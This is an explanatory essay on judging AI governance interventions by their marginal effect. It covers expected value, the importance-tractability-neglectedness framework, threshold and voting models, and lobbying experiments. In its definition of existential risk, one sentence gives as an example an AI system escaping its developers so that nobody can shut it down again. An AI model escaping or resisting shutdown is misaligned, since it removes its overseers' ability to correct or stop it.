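# Choosing AI governance interventions by their marginal effect

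## What is the marginal effect of an AI governance intervention?

AI governance covers the laws, regulations, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. An intervention is anything a person or organisation can do to change those arrangements, such as funding a campaign, briefing legislators or advising a company. Its marginal effect is the change caused by adding that one action to what everyone else is already doing. Economists use "marginal" in the same sense, to describe the cost or benefit of one more unit rather than of all units together.

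Marginal effect matters to someone choosing between interventions, such as a donor with a fixed sum to give or a graduate with a few working years to give. Either could help pass a national AI law, improve safety practice inside an AI company (for instance, the tests a model must pass before release), or train the staff who advise legislators and regulators. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *AI policy in the US government*, expects the US federal government to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world, because it has jurisdiction over the most prominent AI companies and over key parts of the chip supply chain. This is a reason to work on the national law. But 80,000 Hours also thinks that putting a policy into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with it, which is a reason to train staff. Neither point settles the choice, because one more person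 can change very little even in a very important institution.

### The basic terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, includes permanent human disempowerment and dystopia in the term. An example would be an AI system that escapes its developers and that nobody can ever shut down again. A massive cyberattack carried out with AI would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one by itself. Small changes in existential risk are easier to write in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

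Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A campaign with a 2% chance of winning a law worth 500 units, and a 98% chance of winning nothing, has an expected value of 10 units.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the action. If a company was going to publish its safety plan anyway, a campaign for publication had no effect on whether the plan was published, even if it appeared the day after the campaign began.

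The aggregate effect is the change that all actions of one kind cause together. A national legislature's AI advisers may together transform the laws it writes, while the marginal effect of hiring one more is small.

A national-level forecast gives the probability that a country's government will do or achieve something, such as "a 30% chance that the US Congress passes a binding law on advanced AI by 2030" (an illustrative figure).

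### The chance of an outcome and the change in that chance

Write P(outcome) for how likely an outcome is, all things considered. The marginal effect of an action on that outcome is a different quantity:

ΔP = P(outcome if I act) − P(outcome if I do not)

The value of acting then follows:

value of acting = ΔP × value of the outcome − value of the best alternative use of the same resources

P can be high while ΔP is close to zero, as a vote in the US Congress shows. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours reports in *Technical governance*, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies get remote access to export-controlled AI chips. Passage was close to certain by the time members voted, and no single vote mattered, because 174 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat the measure. Whoever built that majority in earlier years may have had a large effect,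 but persuading a 370th member in the last week would have had practically none.

ΔP can also be negative, so its sign needs to be justified as well as its size. 80,000 Hours warns that people working on AI policy in government can accidentally do harm, for example by tying AI safety to one political camp, which makes it easier for the other to dismiss. It adds that a harmful government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report.

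The counterfactual enters the calculation twice. The first place is ΔP, which compares the outcome with the world in which the person does nothing. *Shapley values*, by Nuño Sempere, defines counterfactual value in general as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent. Sempere criticises this definition for the odd results it can produce, but his objection is largely about how to share credit among several contributors. The second place is the last term, because money or years spent on one intervention can't be spent on others. Abraham Rowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, applies this second point to organisations that direct other people's donations. An adviser who moves a million dollars into AI policy from a nearly useless project has done far more good than one who moves it from a project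 almost as good as the AI policy work.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Outcome A, a disclosure law that most legislators already favour, is 60% likely. Outcome B, a stricter rule on testing that few people have worked on, is 5% likely. The same sum of money would raise the chance of A by 0.001 percentage points or the chance of B by 0.1 points. Each outcome is worth 1,000 units.

| | Chance without the action | Chance with the action | ΔP | ΔP × 1,000 units |
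|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 60% | 60.001% | 0.001 points | 0.01 units |
| Outcome B | 5% | 5.1% | 0.1 points | 1 unit |

A is twelve times as likely as B, yet the action aimed at B is worth 100 times as much. Once the value of the best alternative is subtracted, choosing A is worth 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 units, so the donor gives up nearly all the good the money could have done. Funding A would be the better choice only if A were more than 100 times as valuable as B. A donor who picks B should still expect it to fail, since the probability of failure is 94.9% even after the money is spent.

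P limits how large ΔP can be. If an outcome is already 99% likely, an intervention can raise its probability by one percentage point at most. Otherwise, P is little help in estimating ΔP, which depends on who decides, how close the decision is to changing, and whether the intervention reaches the people deciding.

### Why the next contribution differs from the average one

*EA Concept: Thinking at the Margin*, an introductory page from the effective altruism movement (people who try to use evidence to do the most good they can), uses water and diamonds to illustrate the difference between average and marginal value. Water keeps everyone alive, so its average value is very high, but another gallon is worth almost nothing to someone with a tap. Diamonds are far less useful on average, but one more diamond sells for a lot because diamonds are scarce. *EA Concept* applies the same reasoning to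 charities, where a donor needs to know what the next donation will do, and the good record of past donations is only indirect evidence of that.

For most work, the next contribution does less than the average one. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the usual reason, that people take the best opportunities first. The first adviser on a legislative committee who understands how AI models work may correct a basic error in a bill, while the twentieth will mostly check what the other nineteen wrote. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* points out that the marginal effect is below the average when returns diminish and above it when they increase.

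Increasing returns matter in politics. When a bill is one vote short of a majority, one more vote produces the entire legal change. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (2023), published in *Economics and Philosophy*, argues that methods for assessing charities assume benefits vary continuously with the scale of the work, which is false in many contexts. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, likewise questions whether diminishing returns are a safe assumption when the aim is to change large institutions. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase, particularly within organisations, but regards diminishing returns as the norm across whole problem areas. These positions are partly compatible, because a field can have diminishing returns overall while a particular campaign within it has a threshold. The campaign's returns are the relevant ones for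 someone choosing an intervention.

An intervention's marginal effect also excludes work that somebody else would have done anyway. Mass immunisation of children is among the most effective things anyone can do for global health, yet 80,000 Hours doubts that it will be a top opportunity for a new donor, because governments and several major foundations already pursue it vigorously. Likewise, if a ministry would otherwise have hired an almost equally good candidate, the marginal effect of its hire is the difference between the two, plus whatever the other candidate does elsewhere. This is one reason to look at less crowded places, such as US state governments, where 80,000 Hours finds roles less competitive than federal ones. However, a federal law could later override what the states have done.

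### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few people making this choice can estimate ΔP with confidence. Many instead use three rougher quantities: how large a problem is, how easy it is to make progress on, and how little others are doing about it.

The framework grew out of work by Holden Karnofsky at GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose GiveWell Labs project became the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. A forerunner from 2012, Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection*, holds that most of the variation in how much good a philanthropist does comes from the choice of cause, which was also the step where donors asked the fewest critical questions. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, proposed to look for causes with unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. A year later Karnofsky, in *Narrowing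 down U.S. Policy Areas*, adapted the criteria to politics:

- Importance is how much humanitarian benefit a small, medium or large policy victory would bring, where defending a good status quo also counts as a victory.
- Tractability is the prospect of achieving such a victory over the short or long term.
- Crowdedness, the reverse of neglectedness, is how much of the existing advocacy already pushes for similar goals, and whether it leaves gaps.

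Karnofsky said he could judge all three criteria only roughly. On importance, he trusted himself to tell enormous issues from reasonably important ones, and those from minor ones, but not much more. He therefore favoured causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and did relatively well on the others. Coefficient Giving's *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* sorts causes accordingly, classing criminal justice reform as a window of opportunity and labour mobility as an ambitious longshot.

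The quantitative version came from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours later adopted it. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* defines the factors as ratios:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the middle units and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Calculus gives the same result. If V is the value of solving the whole problem, R is the resources now going into it, and p(R) is the share of the problem that those resources solve, then the next unit of resources is worth V × dp/dR. This equals V × (R × dp/dR) × (1/R), where the three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order.

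80,000 Hours measures tractability by estimating what share of the remaining problem doubling the effort would solve. It scores a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction. So for an all-or-nothing problem, the share solved by an extra unit of work is ΔP, and the product of the three factors is ΔP times the value of the outcome.

A rough calculation illustrates the marginal effect of adding one person to the field. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 49 organisations and about 500 full-time staff in non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. One more person increases that staff by 0.2%. If, purely for illustration, doubling the field would solve 1% of the problem and solving all of it would lower existential risk by 10 percentage points, one extra person would lower existential risk by 10 × 0.01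 / 500 = 0.0002 percentage points, or 0.02 basis points. The field was growing by roughly 30% a year, and with 650 staff the effect would fall to about 0.015 basis points.

Only the headcount input comes from data. The 1% is a guess, and the result depends mostly on it. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) describes the three criteria as proximate metrics for cost-effectiveness. The organization now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, because a cause that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. Its example is the American movement to allow more housing, which it funded early and which has since won major laws in New York and California. The analyst also chooses the boundaries of a "problem". 80,000 Hours notes that narrow, carefully chosen problems tend to score better than broad ones, so that malaria beats global health,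 and a motivated person could exploit this.

The framework also tends to favour problems with diminishing returns. In 2022 the philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed a variant that, according to the EA Forum, also covers constant and increasing returns. They replaced neglectedness with a factor for how existing work changes the cost-effectiveness of further work.

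A more immediate problem for the donor and the graduate is that the 0.02 basis points describes the average newcomer to the whole field, so it is the same for the person who drafts the national law, the one who advises the company and the one who trains the staff. In *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, Robert Wiblin (2016) presents the three criteria as an alternative for cases where calculating cost-effectiveness directly is impractical, and says that one large mistake does less damage when using them. That is a reasonable argument for using them to pick a field. For choices within the field, Michael Dickens makes a persuasive point in *Evaluation Frameworks* (2016) that a person ultimately wants to know the true marginal impact of the effort.

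### Two ways of choosing

One way to assess that impact is to estimate ΔP directly for each intervention, using evidence about how votes, campaigns, hiring and company decisions respond to attempts to influence them. The other is to choose based on a national-level forecast, working on national policy if governments will probably pass strong AI laws and elsewhere if they probably won't. A 2022 dispute over national AI policy centered on whether that inference is sound. The forecast has the practical advantage that anyone can check it once the deadline has passed, whereas nobody can check ΔP this way because only one of the two worlds it compares ever happens.

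## How is expected value computed when one action will probably change nothing?

Most political outcomes have a threshold. A bill needs a majority, a candidate needs more votes than the opponent, and a company's executives need a certain amount of pressure before they change a policy. One more donation or adviser usually doesn't move the result across the threshold. The contribution still has an expected value, because the result might be close enough for it to matter. The probability that it changes the result is called the pivotal probability. This equals ΔP for any outcome that either happens or doesn't, provided the action never turns a success into a failure.

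### The threshold model

Let M be the margin, the support an outcome gets minus the support it needs. The outcome happens if M is above zero. Nobody knows M in advance, so a forecaster spreads probability over its possible values using a density f(m). For a bill, M is measured in votes, and f(m) is approximately the probability that the margin is m votes.

Now suppose an action raises the margin by a small amount δ. With the action, the outcome happens if M + δ is above zero, which is the same as M being above −δ. The action therefore changes the result only if M would have landed between −δ and 0. The probability of that is the area under f between those two points. Over such a short interval f hardly changes, so the area is close to a rectangle of height f(0) and width δ:

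ΔP = P(−δ < M ≤ 0) ≈ f(0) × δ

expected value ≈ f(0) × δ × V

V is the value of the outcome, and the value of the best alternative still has to come off the total.

Two imaginary bills show what the density does. Both margins follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

| | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Chance of passing | Gain from one extra vote | Gain from ten extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
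| Bill 1 | −10 votes | 10 votes | 16% | 2.4 points | 34 points |
| Bill 2 | 0 votes | 40 votes | 50% | 1.0 point | 10 points |

An extra vote raises Bill 1's chance of passing by more than twice as much as Bill 2's, even though Bill 2 is three times as likely to pass. Bill 2's possible margins spread over a range four times as wide, so its margin is less likely to be close to zero. Bill 2 might concern a new issue on which nobody has counted likely votes, while Bill 1's supporters know that they are roughly ten votes short.

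More uncertainty can raise or lower the effect of an extra vote. For a normal distribution with a mean of −10, the density at zero is highest when the standard deviation is 10. If the standard deviation were 3, the bill would fail so predictably that an extra vote would add only 0.05 percentage points to its chance of passing.

An intervention rarely secures a whole vote. A briefing with a 5% chance of winning over one legislator has a δ of 0.05 votes, so it raises the chance that Bill 1 passes by about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 830. If the law is worth 1,000 units, the briefing's expected value is about 1.2 units.

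The rectangle approximation is accurate when δ is small compared with the spread of possible margins and f has no sharp peak or gap near zero. For one vote on Bill 1, the exact gain is 2.5 points, close to the 2.4 in the table. For ten votes, the approximation gives 24 points, but the exact gain is 34 because the density rises over that range.

The other conditions are political. δ should measure the effect in a close contest, so a lobbyist who mostly wins over legislators when a bill is already safe has a δ near zero. Opponents may answer a campaign with one of their own, and whatever they win back is subtracted from δ. V should be the value of a law that barely passed, which the next legislature may find easy to repeal.

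The calculation doesn't need an exact V. If the best alternative to the briefing is worth 1 unit, the briefing is the better choice whenever the law is worth more than about 830 units. *When You Don't Know the Optimal Answer*, an essay on decisions under uncertainty, applies similar reasoning to AI policy. It argues with fair confidence that governments should give AI safety more weight than they do now, without specifying how much they should ultimately give it. That judgment is enough to choose a direction, but whether a particular donation is better than the best alternative still depends on f(0) and δ.

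### Outcomes without a formal vote

A company deciding whether to let outsiders test its models holds no vote that anyone could count. An analyst can still treat the chance p of the outcome as an S-shaped function of the effort x that its supporters put in:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + kx))

Here a stands for everything other than effort that helps or hinders the outcome, and k for how strongly the outcome responds to effort. Differentiating gives the effect of a little more effort:

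dp/dx = k × p × (1 − p)

This logistic model is the threshold model with a particular f. The outcome happens when a + kx plus a random term is above zero, where the random term follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal. The density at the threshold is then exactly p(1 − p), and one unit of effort moves the margin by k.

| Chance of the outcome, p | p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
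|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4% |

The slope is only slightly lower at 30% than at 50%, and at 10% it is still more than a third of its maximum. It becomes very small only when the outcome is nearly impossible or nearly certain, and it is the same at 99% as at 1%.

The table can't rank interventions because it leaves out k. An outcome at 10% is easier to move than one at 50% if its k is more than 2.8 times as large, and differences of that size are easy to produce. Matching the logistic slope to the two bills gives a k of about 0.18 per vote for Bill 1 and 0.04 for Bill 2. By p(1 − p) alone, Bill 2 looks almost twice as easy to move, but Bill 1 is easier because its k is about 4.5 times as large.

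A forecast of 30% contains no information about k, so k has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how often similar campaigns changed similar decisions. The S shape is also only an assumption. For example, if one stubborn executive controls a company's decision, extra effort may achieve nothing until that executive leaves.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Researchers have studied f(0) most closely in elections, where polls provide a forecast of the margin and the result is a count. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. Americans choose a president through the Electoral College, in which nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. A vote therefore has to pass two tests:

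P(decisive) = P(the winner needs the state) × P(the state is tied, given that the winner needs it)

"What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?" estimates the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. It multiplies the probability that the voter's state is necessary for an Electoral College win by the probability that the state's vote is tied in that event. Both probabilities were computed a week before the election, using state-by-state forecasts based on the latest polls. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and around 1 in 100 billion in the least competitive places.

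This method works even if no forecast predicts an exact tie. pakremp, an election modeller who applied it to 2016, starts with a large number of simulated elections and keeps those in which the state's electoral votes are critical. The first factor is the share of all simulations that are kept. The modeller then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the state's margin, measured in votes, in the kept simulations and uses them to fit a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom (a bell curve with fat tails). The second factor, the chance of a tie, is the height of that curve at zero.

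Suppose a state is critical in 5% of simulations, and that in those simulations its margin has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100,000 votes. The probability density at zero is 0.375 / 100,000, or about 1 in 270,000. Multiplying by 5% gives a chance of about 1 in 5.3 million that one vote is decisive.

The condition in the second factor matters most in one-sided states. If California were tied, the Republican would probably be winning comfortably elsewhere, and neither candidate would need California. The shape of the tails also matters in these states. When the expected margin is five standard deviations from zero, the fat-tailed curve gives a density at zero more than 1,700 times that of a normal curve with the same scale. So the figure of 1 in 100 billion depends largely on an assumption about tails, whereas the figure for Colorado depends mainly on polls.

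Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in 2007 that even such a small chance of deciding an election can justify the trouble of voting, if the voter cares about other people. The chance falls roughly in proportion to the size of the electorate, but the number of people affected by the result grows in the same proportion, so the expected benefit to others stays about the same. If the chance is 1 in 60 million, a voter who thinks the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million people multiplies it by $30 billion and gets an expected value of $500. The expected value would be practically nothing if the voter counted only their own benefit.

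Many philosophers thought the expected value of a vote was much lower. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, discusses an influential example by the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which electing the better candidate is worth $33 billion, there are 122,293,322 voters, and each has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. The expected value of one more vote for her is then $4.77 × 10^−2650.

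Brennan's example uses the binomial model, which treats every vote as an independent toss of a coin whose bias the analyst knows exactly. Over so many tosses, chance errors average out, so the standard deviation of the margin is only about 11,000 votes. The expected lead is 1.2 million votes, which puts a tie 110 standard deviations away. Real forecasts are much less precise. With the same expected lead and electorate but a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in the lead (an illustrative figure), f(0) would be about 1 in 13 million and the vote would be worth about $2,600.

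Barnett avoids choosing a full model of elections. He uses two weaker assumptions about the votes of everyone else:

- Partial Unimodality: the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as to get any particular smaller share.
- Narrow Upsets: if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent.

In an election with a million voters and a favourite who has a 90% chance of winning, there is a 10% chance of an upset. By Narrow Upsets, there is at least a 5% chance that the favourite gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains 50,000 possible vote counts, and by Partial Unimodality a tie is at least as likely as any of the others. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5% / 50,000, or one in a million. In general, if u is the chance of an upset and N is the number of voters,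 the chance d of a decisive vote is at least 10u/N.

He then computes the expected benefit of a vote as ½ × B × d, where B is the total social benefit of electing the better candidate. The ½ appears because the better candidate would have won half of all ties anyway, by coin flip. This agrees with f(0) × V. With a fixed number of other voters, the margin moves in steps of two, so the probability of an exact tie is twice the density f(0), and the factors of 2 and ½ cancel. If the government collects roughly $10,000 in tax revenue per citizen a year and one candidate would spend it 5% more efficiently, the average benefit is $500 per person. A vote is then worth at least $250 to the public whenever d is at least 1/N.

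Narrow Upsets has good support. Barnett found twelve US Senate races between 2010 and 2018 in which the polling favourite lost, and in eleven the margin was within ten points. His bound doesn't apply directly to presidential elections, though. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out that a vote can decide a state without deciding the presidency, and that in many states an upset is far less likely than in his cases.

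Partial Unimodality is weaker. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, describe situations in which f dips at the tie. In one, a guru controls 4% of the electorate, so the favourite will get about 52% if the guru stays loyal and about 48% if he defects, and 50% is unlikely either way. Polls that may have missed a whole group of voters produce the same two humps. One explanation for the polling errors of 2016 is that some polls had too few white voters without a college degree. Liron and Enoch don't estimate how often such dips occur. Barnett replied that voters rarely know where a dip is. I think this reply mostly succeeds, because averaging over the dip's possible positions fills it in, but it fails when the chooser knows where the dip is.

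Suppose a bill's margin will be about +20 votes if a party leader supports it and about −20 if the leader opposes it, each with a standard deviation of 5, and the two are equally likely. The bill passes half the time, like Bill 2, but one extra vote adds only about 0.003 percentage points to its chance of passing. Raising the chance of the leader's support by one point raises the bill's chance by about one point.

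### Whether one contribution makes a difference

Moral philosophers have encountered the same problem. Under consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, an act that makes no difference seemingly can't be wrong, even when many such acts together have terrible results. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds this especially troubling because results are what the theory is supposed to handle best.

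Derek Parfit argued in 1984 against dismissing small chances. Barnett quotes his example of nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If every component of every reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, it won't be long before one does. Small chances therefore add up across many acts. But the argument assumes that the engineers know the size of the risk, which people estimating political effects often don't.

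Kagan argues that an act that will probably change nothing may still trigger a threshold. Suppose a butcher orders T more chickens after every T sales, rather than one after each sale. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in T chance of triggering the production of T chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken whatever T is. Peter Singer had reasoned in the same way that a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds is as good as the certainty of sparing ten.

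In the threshold model, Kagan's argument requires f to be flat. The customer must be equally likely to be anywhere between one order and the next, so that f(0) = 1/T, with V = T chickens. This assumption is easiest to accept when thresholds recur. Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, distinguishes these periodic thresholds from singular ones, and a vote on a law has a singular threshold. With a single threshold and N contributors, the average effect is V/N, and the expected effect of one contribution equals that average only if f(0) = 1/N. Showing that f(0) has this value requires evidence about the particular contest.

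Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the evidence often points to a much smaller effect than Kagan's reasoning suggests. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that buying a shirt causes about one more shirt to exist. The right answer is practically zero, because there is almost no chance that this month's sales will be exactly 18,001. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes to dog food plants, and that these can be small as long as they are reliable. He concludes that the chance of making a difference depends much more on the distance to the tipping point than on the number of people involved.

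Budolfson therefore needs f to be close to zero at the threshold, which requires a chooser who knows roughly where the threshold is and where the total will fall. Hedden attacks this requirement in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. Buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and a threshold that is crossed less often usually has a larger effect when it is crossed. Even if ranchers raise the same number of cattle next year whatever happens to prices, lower profits may later keep new ranchers out of the business. The chooser in the story is simply given Richard's sales records and printing rule, but not even industry experts could say where the thresholds for global chicken production are. Without that knowledge, the buyer's f is nearly flat again.

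I think Hedden is right about chickens, but his argument is less helpful to someone trying to pass a law. He accepts that voting is different because polls show voters roughly how close an election is. Legislators' public positions and private headcounts give similar information about a bill, often more precisely. The House vote on chip exports was 369 to 22, which is 173 votes more than a majority, and anyone following the bill could have roughly known that margin beforehand.

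Hedden also notes that Budolfson's argument would hold, even when nobody knows the exact numbers, if someone arranged the system to keep the total away from the threshold. He sees little reason to expect this in the global chicken market. Legislative leaders, however, have a motive to do it, since they prefer not to lose votes they have scheduled. A bill's real threshold may then come earlier, when the leaders decide whether to schedule a vote on it.

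The disagreement is mostly about what the chooser knows, and no general argument can settle it. Aylsworth and Pham likewise conclude that the threshold argument can't give a fully general prescription for collective action. A donor to a campaign can at least ask for its vote count. If Bill 1 were 30 votes short instead of 10, with the same standard deviation, an extra vote would raise its chance of passing by about 0.04 percentage points, a fiftieth of the earlier figure.

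The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell doubts that buffers are an objection. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), he argues that if a buffer is so thick that one person shouldn't bother, a group of like-minded people usually shouldn't bother either, so the advice to the individual and the group doesn't conflict. This seems correct for a group too small to breach the buffer. A group large enough to breach it is different, and the first donor's δ may then have to include the other donors whom the first gift attracts.

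Nefsky raises a more basic doubt. Chappell's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) separates Nefsky's worry about tiny chances, which draws on Budolfson, from her worry about acts that could make only a tiny difference at best. The second worry goes back to Parfit's harmless torturers. Each of many people flips a switch that raises the current through a victim by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. If no single flip makes the pain worse, there is no threshold for f(0) to refer to.

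Hedden replies that "exactly as painful as" is a transitive relation, like "exactly as tall as". If every state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which is false. So at least one flip must make the pain worse, even if the victim can't tell which. Nefsky had accused Kagan of dismissing the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain turns a non-heap into a heap. That charge doesn't apply to Hedden's argument, because it is about how painful a state is and doesn't require a sharp line between painful and painless.

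This dispute hardly matters for a bill, since the rules fix the number of votes it needs. It matters more for an aim such as improving a company's safety culture, where no one could name the memo or meeting that made the difference.

### Outcomes that come in degrees

Many political results vary by degree instead of being simply won or lost, and Chappell's answer to Nefsky applies to them. In *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), he argues that either many contributions each make a small difference or a few trigger a large one, and that the expected value is much the same in both cases. He defends this further in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013).

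The threshold model handles degrees by giving each step its own threshold. If step i lies at margin tᵢ and adds value Vᵢ, the steps add up:

expected value ≈ δ × [f(t₁) × V₁ + f(t₂) × V₂ + …]

Suppose a law on AI models is certain to pass, but the strictness of its testing clause is undecided. Support for strictness is uncertain, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If support reaches −5, the clause makes companies publish their own test results, which is worth 20 units. At 5, it also requires certain tests, worth another 30, and at 20 it adds outside auditors, worth another 50. These numbers are invented. One more point of support adds 0.70 units of expected value through the first step, 1.06 through the second and 0.27 through the third, or about 2.0 in total. An analyst who valued the law at 100 units with auditors and zero without them would get 0.54 and miss nearly three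 quarters of the effect.

Adding up works only if an analyst can compare the steps. Hedden allows that two outcomes may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. A clause that protects whistleblowers and one that funds inspectors might be on a par. He argues that consequentialists can still favour contributing in such cases, but they need a further rule for choosing between options on a par, which multiplying probabilities by values doesn't provide.

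### Chains of steps

Passing a law is seldom enough. It has to get through committee, win the floor vote, get a signature and then change what companies do. The chance of the whole chain is the product of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

P(all) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × …

Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing committee, then a 50% chance on the floor, an 80% chance of being signed and a 50% chance of being effectively enforced. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of an enforced law. A briefing that adds one percentage point to the chance of passing the floor vote raises the chance of an enforced law by 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points. If an enforced law is worth 1,000 units and an unenforced one nothing, the briefing is worth 2.4 units. Considering only the floor vote would give 10. An extra point on the signature would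 be worth only 1.5 units, because the signature is already more likely than passage on the floor.

It is easy to forget that each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A governor who signs 40% of technology bills may sign 80% of those that passed with support from both parties, so using 40% would halve the estimate. A change that makes one step more likely can also make another less likely. If the sponsors of this law drop its enforcement agency to win votes, its chance of passing a floor vote might rise from 50% to 60% while the chance of effective enforcement falls from 50% to 30%. The overall chance of an enforced law would then drop from 12% to under 9%.

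## How much does one action move a legislature or an election?

The briefing that added one percentage point to a bill's chance on the floor and the briefing with a 5% chance of winning over a legislator were invented examples, but political scientists have measured the effects of some real actions. Their best evidence comes from field experiments, in which a working campaign randomly chooses which legislators or voters to contact. The contacted and uncontacted groups are then alike on average, so if their later behavior differs by more than luck would explain, the contact caused the difference. None of these experiments involved an AI bill, so applying them to AI policy requires judging how similar the cases are.

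### Calls and letters from constituents

In 2011 a coalition in Michigan campaigned for a law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned state legislators to get no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to their legislator's office. Targeted legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote.

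That is a very large effect for so little work. A campaign that reached 20 legislators this way, with 22 calls each, would gain 2.4 votes on average. Supporters of Bill 1 in the threshold model were about ten votes short, and this gain would raise the bill's chance of passing from 16% to 22%.

The estimate can't be very precise, though, because Michigan has only 148 state legislators and each vote in the smaller of the two groups shifted the result by more than a percentage point. Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. Bergan (2015) suggests that constituents rarely contact state legislators about most issues, so a small number of calls may be enough. He expects smaller effects on issues that are more publicized or more partisan. A state AI bill that few newspapers have covered might resemble the Michigan bill, but one that the largest technology companies are fighting in public probably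 wouldn't.

*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the EA Forum, reports an even larger effect from an earlier experiment by Bergan, in which about three emails per legislator in New Hampshire raised support for a bill by 20 points. Each of those legislators represents only about 3,000 people. Members of the US Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so 22 calls over two weeks would be about 1% of what an office receives. Interest groups have also already used the same kind of connected call to reach Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Off the Hook*.

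Later evidence supports the direction of the effect more than its size. In a 2020 experiment by Yan, summarised in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), a call from an interest group's own staff made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them.

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two Bergan experiments to estimate the cost of changing a legislative outcome by sending messages to legislators. Its model multiplies the change in a legislator's vote per message by the number of legislators, and then by the chance that a small shift in votes changes the outcome. On this model, changing one outcome takes 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The paper puts the cost, mostly volunteers' time, at about $3.1 million for a bill in California and $58 million for a federal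 one. The model isn't meant for campaigns of that size, so the cost of a small change is more useful. For Congress, this is roughly $580,000 for each percentage point added to the chance of changing the outcome.

The federal price is mostly extrapolated from a state figure, which the author scales up by population and then doubles because Congress gets more attention. The model also gives every message the same effect, although the Michigan legislators who got 65 calls were no more supportive than those who got 22. If the first few calls have nearly all the effect, a campaign should contact every undecided legislator only a few times.

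### Getting a meeting

Groups that brief legislators on AI usually want half an hour with someone senior. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether political donations help groups get such meetings. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. All the representatives belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. Everyone who would attend was a campaign donor. The emails described the attendees as donors to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents to the other 127.

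A member of Congress or a chief of staff agreed to meet 12.5% of the groups labelled as donors and 2.4% of those labelled as constituents. Including all senior staff raises the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, though they rest on few meetings (eight against three in the first comparison). The label mostly changed who attended and made little difference to whether a group got any meeting at all (48% against 43%).

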